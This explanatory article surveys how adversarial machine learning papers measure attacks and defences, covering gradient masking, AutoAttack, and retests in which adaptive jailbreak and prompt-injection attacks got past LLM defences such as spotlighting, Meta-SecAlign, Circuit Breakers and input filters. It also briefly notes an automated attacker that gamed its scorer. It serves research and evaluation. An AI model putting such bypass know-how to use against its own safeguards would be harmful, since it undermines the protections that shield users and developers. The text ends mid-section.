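# How adversarial machine learning papers evaluate attacks and defences, and what their incentives reward

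## What attack and defence papers claim, and how the claims are measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine learning models behave when someone is trying to make them fail. Most papers in the field present an attack or a defence. An attack paper describes a method for making a model misbehave and reports how often the method works. A defence paper describes a change to a model, or to the software around it, and reports how often attacks still work afterwards. Many papers do some of both, since researchers test new attacks on defended models and new defences against attacks.

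Much of the research since about 2017 concerns either image classifiers or language models. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker might make each pixel in a photograph of a cat a shade lighter or darker, so that the classifier labels it a lorry while any person still sees a cat. The most familiar attack on language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. If a film studio trains a chatbot never to give away the ending of its new film, a user who finds a wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending has jailbroken it. In a related attack, prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the model reads, such as a line hidden in a web page that makes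 a shopping assistant recommend one brand of kettle against its user's wishes.

The literature is large and hard to count. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to count more than 250,000 papers about language models published in the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, nearly 50,000 of them on safety. "Safety" covers far more than attacks and defences. In four curated reading lists for roughly the same period, Chu and colleagues found 258 papers on jailbreaks and 39 on prompt injection, but these lists include only the more visible work. For adversarial examples, the best record is a list that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept until September 2025. It had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda University (2026) then trained a classifier on Carlini's list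 to continue it, and by 1 September 2026 the classifier had added 2,806 papers, some of them on neighbouring topics such as data poisoning. Nobody can rerun the experiments in more than a small fraction of these papers, so readers rely heavily on the headline numbers they report.

### What the attacker may do

Those numbers mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could tamper with the model's internals. An attack must also stay within the stated limits to refute a defence's claim. If a paper claims that its defence withstands changes up to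 a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different kind of change may teach the field something, but it does not refute that claim.

An attacker may want the model to output any wrong label or one particular label. The maker of a malware detector, for instance, may worry only about malicious programs that are labelled harmless. The attacker usually has either white-box access, which exposes the model's internals, or black-box access, which only allows sending inputs and reading outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also recognises gray-box attacks, where the attacker might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical of the three and white-box attacks as the way to test against the worst case. Defence papers on image classifiers generally assume white-box access, since a model that withstands a fully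 informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but not necessarily vice versa. The choice also reflects Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system's designer should assume the enemy knows how it works.

White-box access helps attackers little unless they use what it reveals about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks because all existing attacks were developed and tuned against existing defences, and will probably perform badly against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its robustness. For example, gradient masking makes a defence's gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. They describe an evaluation that uses only non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility".

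### Robust accuracy

A paper on image classifiers typically reports two figures for its target model, the model under attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image.

The usual limit on the change is 8/255. A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower every one of them by at most 8, which a person can hardly see. With the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the definition is

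$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

where $x_i$ is a test image, $y_i$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier and $\delta$ the attacker's change, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum picks out the most damaging change for each image, so an image scores only if *every* permitted change leaves its label correct.

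Nobody can compute this directly for a realistic classifier. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 colour values. Each value can take up to 17 whole-number settings within the limit, so a single picture has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Random sampling can miss rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one input in a billion, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

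So researchers search for harmful changes instead, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from the original image, PGD computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error. It moves every value one small step in the direction that increases the error, brings any value that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. Against an undefended classifier this takes almost no time. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of three steps per image to fool an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, with half the usual limit. Against defended models, most attacks that succeed do so early, but some take thousands of steps.

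A search of this kind covers only some of the permitted changes. If $R$ is the true robust accuracy and $R_A$ is the accuracy that remains after a particular attack $A$, then

$$R \le R_A .$$

*New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a software library of attacks, explains that an attack that fools the model on an image proves the model can fail there, while a failed attack leaves open whether a different one would succeed. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 clean images right. If a weak attack makes it misclassify 20 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 70%. If a better attack makes the same model misclassify 60, the figure drops to 30%. The model's true robust accuracy is therefore 30% or lower.

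The gap can be as wide in practice as in that invented case. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with established ones. For every established attack, the measured robust accuracy was in some cases at least 50.4 percentage points higher than under the new attack. The paper was promoting its own method, but this matters little because each adversarial example it found proves that the model fails on that input. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used attacks that need no gradients to reduce the accuracy of several recently published defences to near zero. They describe the measured figure as a surrogate for the true risk and warn that a model may be optimised for the surrogate. Certified methods prove a lower bound on robust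 accuracy, but Croce and colleagues note that these bounds are often far below the real value, and their leaderboard, RobustBench, relies on upper bounds.

Researchers who propose a defence also test it by attacking it, and skimping on the attack raises their score, whereas on most machine learning benchmarks skimping lowers the score because a poorly tuned classifier makes more mistakes. Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation. Doldo and colleagues estimate that one test on ImageNet with 1,000 PGD steps per image takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training. Researchers can test too weakly without acting in bad faith. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because it requires showing that no attack works, and they observe that after a long effort to build a defence, it is easy to believe in it once the standard attacks have failed.

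Attack papers have a better incentive than defence papers, at least when testing the new attack, because working harder on it legitimately raises the measured result. The problem returns with the baseline, the existing or simplest method that authors compare with a new one. They usually have to run the baseline too, and they have less reason to work hard on it.

Baselines matter for defences as well. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, meaning models trained with adversarial examples, with that of ordinary models. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

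| Test images and limit on the change | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, total (Euclidean) change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 91.00% |

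The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy; the leader in 2021 had 66.56% robust accuracy. Bunzel complains that papers almost never give the last column, so readers cannot tell how much clean accuracy the defence loses. The size of that loss also depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. On average, the clean accuracy of the 98 defended models is 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary model and 7.59 points below that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

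### Attack success rate

For language models the standard figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the researchers count as achieved. In its simplest form, with one attempt per goal,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, r_i)$$

where $q_i$ is a goal, usually a request that the model ought to refuse, $r_i$ is the target model's response to the attacker's version of that request, and $J$ is the judge: a person, a word list or another model that returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. Authors of attacks want a high ASR and authors of defences a low one. If an attack gets several attempts per goal, the authors also need a rule for counting them, and a common one credits the goal if any attempt succeeds.

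The formula is much like the one for images, but $J$ is different. For an image, $J$ checks whether the model's label matches the correct one, which the makers of the test set recorded before the attack. There is no such label for whether a response is harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) argues that success has become partly subjective, because whether free text does harm or breaks the developer's policy is a matter of interpretation. People without the relevant expertise may be unable to tell whether a set of technical instructions would work. A response can also be unhelpful without being a refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its ASR was 96.0% when a word list was used to detect refusals,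 and 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. In a check of 50 responses from one target model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a judge that applies the success criterion badly and a criterion that is itself poor. It illustrates the second problem with a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. A judge could apply this rule without error, but the resulting ASR would not measure safety. Real criteria are more sensible, but the six automated judges in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) still define success in different ways.

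Jailbreaks also have no limit on the permitted change, since the prompt may be any text. Rando and colleagues point out that this admits trivial cases, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has already typed. The lack of a limit also makes it harder to search for attacks. Automated attacks on image models found worse inputs than people could, but they report that people working by hand still did better than automated methods against language models. A low ASR under an automated attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence. The inequality from the image setting also no longer holds, because the reported ASR can be above or below the true value. A judge that mistakes useless answers for harmful ones raises it, while a weak attack lowers it.

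Rando and colleagues record the view that jailbreaks might be conceptually simpler than the older problem of misclassification, since the developer has to prevent a behaviour whatever the context and need not get every label right. They also accept that showing a deployed model can produce harmful content is useful even when nobody can say precisely how harmful it is. This supports single demonstrations, which don't require a success rate, but gives less support to rankings.

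### From a number to a claim

Most papers rank methods. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores 0.65 on a system where an older one scores 0.40. These scores describe what happened in the experiment, but they support the claim that the new method is better only if they estimate comparable things. The quantity in the world that a reported number should estimate is called the estimand. No medical journal would accept that a new drug is superior because its patients' two-year survival rate was higher than the three-year rate for patients on the old drug. Chouldechova and colleagues find that such mismatches are common in jailbreak studies.

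The imagined team had many chances to create one. It chose the requests, the model to try them on, the number of attempts each method would get, and who or what would judge the responses. It also chose the older method and how carefully to tune it. A team publishing a defence makes most of the same choices and also picks the attacks used to test it.

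## Image-classifier defences that failed when retested

Between 2017 and 2020, four studies retested other teams' published image-classifier defences with stronger attacks than the designers had used. Many of the defences did far worse than originally reported, which showed how much the results depend on the choice of attack.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, defences meant to classify adversarial examples correctly had a poor record, so several teams tried to detect the examples and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers of this kind. They considered an attacker who does not know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it was trained but cannot see its parameters.

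Several of the original papers relied on quick, weak attacks. One detector, which uses the output of the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples that such attacks produced. Against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade detection, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. When they designed the attack to target the classifier and the detector together, it fooled both with changes too small to see.

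"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes attacks that evaded all ten of the detectors it tested. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One worked only on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, because the usual attacks leave faint marks in the digits' blank borders. CIFAR-10 images don't have these blank borders, so the same detector failed on them.

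The detector that held up best runs each image through the network many times, switching off random neurons each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it. Had they stopped there, they would have reported that the detector worked. Instead, they worked out that the quantity their attack was optimising was poorly suited to gradient search. They wrote a new objective, which was to make many copies of the network, each with random neurons switched off, give the same wrong label. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than before, though still invisible, and they call this the only detector of the ten that they did not completely break.

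### Gradient masking

That first attack failed even though adversarial examples existed, because the gradient gave it no useful direction. A toy classifier shows how this can happen. It takes pictures of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and subtracts the second brightness from the first. It labels the picture "cat" if the result is positive and "lorry" if it is negative. The picture (0.62, 0.48) scores 0.14, so the classifier labels it "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.08.

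The gradient of the score is (1, −1), so the score rises as the first pixel gets brighter and falls as the second does. To lower the score, PGD, the step-by-step search described earlier, darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by 0.02 at each step. After four steps, the classifier labels the image "lorry". Now suppose a defender rounds each brightness to one decimal place before passing the image to the classifier.

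| Step | Picture | Score without rounding | Picture after rounding | Score with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.62, 0.48) | 0.14 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.10 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.52) | 0.06 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.56, 0.54) | 0.02 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.54, 0.56) | −0.02 | (0.5, 0.6) | −0.1 |

PGD fails against the rounded classifier because the gradient is zero. Moving the first pixel from 0.62 to 0.621 changes nothing after rounding, and the same is true of a small change to the second pixel. PGD therefore stays at the original picture however many steps it runs, and the tester records the picture as robust. But (0.54, 0.56) is still within the limit, and the defended classifier still misclassifies it as a lorry, by a wider margin than the undefended classifier did.

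An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it easily. They run the picture through the whole defended classifier, but compute the gradient as if rounding left the picture unchanged. The gradient is then (1, −1) again, and after four steps the classifier labels the picture a lorry. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a general form of this trick, which replaces any step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation, but only when calculating the gradient.

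They also dealt with two other causes of masking. Some defences randomly alter the image or the network, so a gradient computed from one random draw points the wrong way on the next. The attacker solves this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Other defences put the image through a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes, so the attacker rewrites the search in terms of different variables.

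To see how common masking was, Athalye and colleagues took the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. There were nine, and seven of them masked gradients. The new attacks got past six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each paper had set:

- Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness into a string of ones and zeros, fell from a reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.
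- PixelDefend, which uses a model of natural images to clean the input first, fell from 46% to 9%.
- Random resizing and padding of ImageNet pictures fell from 32.8% to 0%.
- A set of image transformations, also on ImageNet, fell from over 60% to 0%.
- Defense-GAN, the partial case, kept 55% on MNIST.

One of the six was a method for telling adversarial images from ordinary ones. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had never meant it as a defence.

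Gradient masking often leaves traces in a paper's own results. A single large step may beat many small ones, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, because it could replace the image altogether, so any failure means the attack is faulty. The thermometer paper reported that a version of its encoded network also trained on adversarial examples kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made on a different model, without any access to the defended one. An attacker who can see the network should never do worse than one who cannot. The retest cut that version's accuracy to 30%, which is lower than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding.

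### AutoAttack and the worst attack on each image

Tailoring an attack to every new defence takes skill and time. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that researchers who tried to follow the published testing guidelines could still evaluate defences incorrectly. They attributed this to the need to tune attacks for each defence. To avoid this, they proposed AutoAttack, the package of four attacks described earlier, which has no settings to tune.

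Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. A third looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it.

The two PGD versions differ in the quantity they try to increase. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

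$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, $p_i$ is the probability computed from the scores, and $y$ is the correct label. If a network is so confident that a computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 and the others to 0, the whole expression is zero. Multiplying every raw score by a thousand has this effect without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a second loss,

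$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $m$ is the highest score among the wrong labels, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores of all. Any constant that multiplies the scores cancels out. For one CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy version left accuracy at 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy, while a variant of the new loss that aims at one wrong label at a time left 41.16%.

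With several attacks, the tester has to combine the results. A natural approach is to report the accuracy under whichever attack did best overall, but this flatters the defence. Suppose two attacks each try to fool a classifier on ten images, where ✗ marks a fooled classifier:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
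| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Worse of the two on each image | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 30% |

The stronger attack overall leaves 50%. But an attacker can try both on every image, and only three images survive both. If $c_i(a)$ is 1 when the classifier gets image $i$ right under attack $a$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a} c_i(a)\;\le\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(a).$$

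The left side matches the earlier definition of robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues recommended this scoring method in 2018, and AutoAttack uses it. The gap is smaller in practice than in the invented table. Across the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main results, the combined figure is at most about 2.2 points below the best single attack's. Running several attacks helps mostly because any one of them may fail badly on a particular model. In one case, the cross-entropy attack was 89 points behind the best of the four.

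Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without a random component, all but one had lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. Thirteen lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, sixteen changed by less than 6 points, while the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40. The one model that didn't drop scored 52.84% under AutoAttack, against a reported 52.81%. Its designers had tested it using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

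### Thirteen defences, ten of them with adaptive attacks

Defence papers almost never included an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them. Eight of the thirteen have comparable accuracy figures, all for CIFAR-10 and with a perturbation limit of about 8/255 unless otherwise marked in the table.

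| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| A new training loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (limit 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR, networks of mixed precision | 13.5% (limit 0.1) | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
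| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |

The remaining five papers used other measures. One detector had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, but the new attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of its examples. The speech defence raised the distortion an attacker needed from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

Carlini (2020) points out in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack of their own. Those ten teams still missed the flaw, often because of a mundane mistake. The ensemble-diversity team, for example, had run PGD for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Trying three times per image brought it to 7%. They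 then added an attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, and a few repeats of that took accuracy to 0%. All of these tools except that last attack were available when the defence first came out.

Another team had attacked its own detector by optimising four objectives at once, so it was hard to tell if the search was making too little progress on one of them. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses a separate detector for each label, to survive retesting. Its designers' attack had tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels, although it needed to fool only one.

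Carlini was most troubled that the defences were failing in the same way as in 2018. Many papers argued at length that their results did not come from gradient masking, and he writes that in every case they did. He slightly overstates this, since the joint paper found no sign of masking in asymmetrical adversarial training and traced its problem to the badly chosen objective. But he is right that no new kind of attack was needed. Tramèr and colleagues used well-known techniques throughout, and they conclude that the problem was how people tested defences.

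### What thirteen out of thirteen proves

The evidence for each failure is solid. Adversarial examples are easy to check, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed to Tramèr and colleagues that the attacks worked. The 2017 results are a little less secure, because seven of the ten detectors had no public code and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

It is much harder to estimate a failure rate from these studies. Tramèr and colleagues chose peer-reviewed defences that clearly illustrated some idea, and if two rested on the same idea they took only one. They reported every defence they initially selected, so they did not drop any that survived. But their selection is not a representative sample of papers, because a dozen modest variations on adversarial training would get one place at most, while each unusual scheme would get its own. Even if the thirteen had been a random sample, thirteen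 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 79% at the 95% confidence level.

The sample could also be biased in the other direction, because the rejected defences may well have been worse than the thirteen. Each of the big conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence submissions at the time, and Carlini says many of the defences posted online have obvious flaws and never get accepted. Croce and Hein could test only models they could obtain or retrain, and some teams never answered their request.

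The 2018 study's figure of seven in nine comes closest to a real failure rate, because the study covered every unproven white-box defence at ICLR 2018. The 2017 study was similarly complete for early detectors. Pooling the four studies would be a mistake, because AutoAttack and the thirteen-defence study share four defences and Carlini took part in three of the studies.

The word "circumvented" also covers very different outcomes. Mixup inference scored 43.9% when retested, close to the 42.5% of the same adversarially trained model without it, so the claimed improvement disappeared but the robustness from adversarial training remained. The error-correcting codes defence lost almost all its robustness.

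### Defences against weaker attackers

A defence that fails against a fully informed attacker might still stop one who can't see inside the model. The researchers who proposed the image-transformation defence told Athalye and colleagues that it may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds the picture. Carlini thinks conferences should accept more papers that make limited claims of this kind, if the threat model is realistic.

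In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues tested nine defences against an attacker who sends images to the defended classifier, records the labels it returns, and uses them to train a copy. The attacker then makes adversarial examples using the copy and tries them on the original. For each defence, Mahmood and colleagues measured how much more accurate the defended network was than an undefended one under the same attack.

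On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points against every version of the attack. Seven also gained less than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, though not the same seven. Only BUZz, which combines several networks and rejects an image unless they all agree, gained more than 25 points on both. It gained 66.7 points against one attack on CIFAR-10, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points, and its designers had built it for this kind of attacker.

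Four of the nine are also among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues retested. Ensemble diversity did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than no defence, error-correcting codes did worse than no defence against all but the least informed attacker, and k-winners-take-all was about level with no defence or slightly below it. The fourth, a statistical detector called The Odds are Odd, gained 31.9 points against one attack on CIFAR-10, but its average gain on Fashion-MNIST was only 2.3. A defence can therefore give some protection against weaker attackers, but most of these gave little.

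Even these gains may be overstated. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that query the defended model directly and adjust the image based on its outputs, because they considered a little randomness enough to defeat them. Tramèr and colleagues say that attacks developed on a copy of the model are often weak, and that direct queries can work as well as gradients if the attacker keeps querying.

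### What survived

Adversarial training has come through the retests best. At each step of training, the designer attacks the current network and then trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. In the version by Madry and colleagues, this means choosing the network's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

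where $\ell$ is the training loss and $\epsilon$ the limit on the change. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed accuracy in 2018, nor that of a related method with more modest claims. Those were the two defences at ICLR that did not mask gradients. Madry later co-wrote the thirteen-defence study, so he was not a neutral party there, but Croce and Hein also found that his model lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

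Adversarial training against one measure of distance gives only limited protection under others, and the network learns to resist only attacks about as strong as those in its training. Several defences made adversarial training worse when designers combined the two, because masked gradients weakened the attack used in training. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

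Certified defences have a proven lower bound on their accuracy, so the 2018 retest left out the two certified defences at ICLR. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack on one certified model, trained on MNIST. Its proven robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, and its measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true value lies between those figures. They add that in 2020 provable methods could not yet compete with adversarial training when harder images were changed by large amounts.

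By the same measure, robust accuracy has risen since then. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best model that Croce and Hein tested scored 59.53%, and the current leader scores 75.28%. The 98 models that Bunzel collected for this setting in 2026, including the leader, all date from 2018 to 2024. Recent papers often report small gains on small networks. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which studies a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, reports 50.45%, 0.46 points above the strongest earlier method of its type.

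AutoAttack remains the standard test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable. However, its figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. For k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack but 0.16% under the tailored attack. Tramèr and colleagues warn that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, and defence designers have been able to study AutoAttack since 2020.

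## Language-model defences that failed when retested

Most papers on language-model defences do not include an adaptive attack, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Many teams test on a static test set, a fixed list of attacks that worked against some earlier model. Others run a generic attack from an earlier paper with little computation and do not adapt it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. By 2020, nearly every paper on an image defence included an adaptive attack, even if it was a weak one.

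Part of the reason is that automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable, while running a list of old attacks takes almost no computation. PGD fools an ordinary image classifier in a few steps. The best-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### How a defence can fit the list

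The usual test for prompt injection is AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where a language model acts as an agent, using tools such as email, a calendar or a bank account. It has more than 900 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Software checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular email. This avoids the argument over what counts as harmful, but the attack texts that come with AgentDojo are fixed.

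A fixed list is easy to pass because it stays the same while the defence changes. Suppose the film studio from the earlier example collects 100 messages that have made its chatbot reveal the ending, and installs a filter that blocks exactly those messages. The ASR on the list falls from 100% to 0%, but a user who changes one word may still get through. Let $f(a)$ be the defended model's response to attack $a$, let $a_i$ be the listed attack for goal $q_i$, and let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Then, for a model that always gives the same response to the same input,

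$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, f(a_i)) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in A} J(q_i, f(a)).$$

Tuning a defence on a fixed list of attacks lowers the static attack success rate (ASR), but may leave unchanged the ASR of an attacker who always finds the best attack.

SecAlign trains a model to ignore simulated injections, which its designers always placed at the end of the material the model reads. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that this taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own request. One Llama model trained this way had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo, but it completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. When they moved about half of the training injections to the beginning, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks and the attack success rate was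 1.9%.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to retest twelve defences that covered a wide range of techniques. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. The attacks came from gradient methods, models trained by reinforcement learning, automated searches guided by a language model, and people. The lead authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, among other places, and the team later published the study at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

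The results by type of defence were as follows:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static tests gave ASRs as low as 1%, but the adaptive search exceeded 95% against both. RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt against jailbreaks, had an ASR of 98%.
- **Training on known attacks.** Meta-SecAlign went from 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, had an ASR of 100%, and the attack on StruQ, an earlier defence against prompt injection, worked in every case tested.
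- **Filtering.** These defences use a separate model to flag suspicious text. The ASR was at least 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel checks whether untrusted text stops a model from repeating a hidden key. The attack got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions. The ASR against it was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew it fully.

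Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring instead of breaking the defence. In the StruQ experiments, for example, one attacker raised its score by using language models' tendency to repeat repetitive text.

The human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote texts to plant in AgentDojo scenarios, watched how the agent reacted and tried again. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the participants together broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so having many participants raised the human score. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

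The full AgentDojo results are more mixed than the headline figures. They cover 80 scenarios, and the search could make up to 800 queries in each. The table gives results for two of the four underlying models, including the median number of queries needed for the first success.

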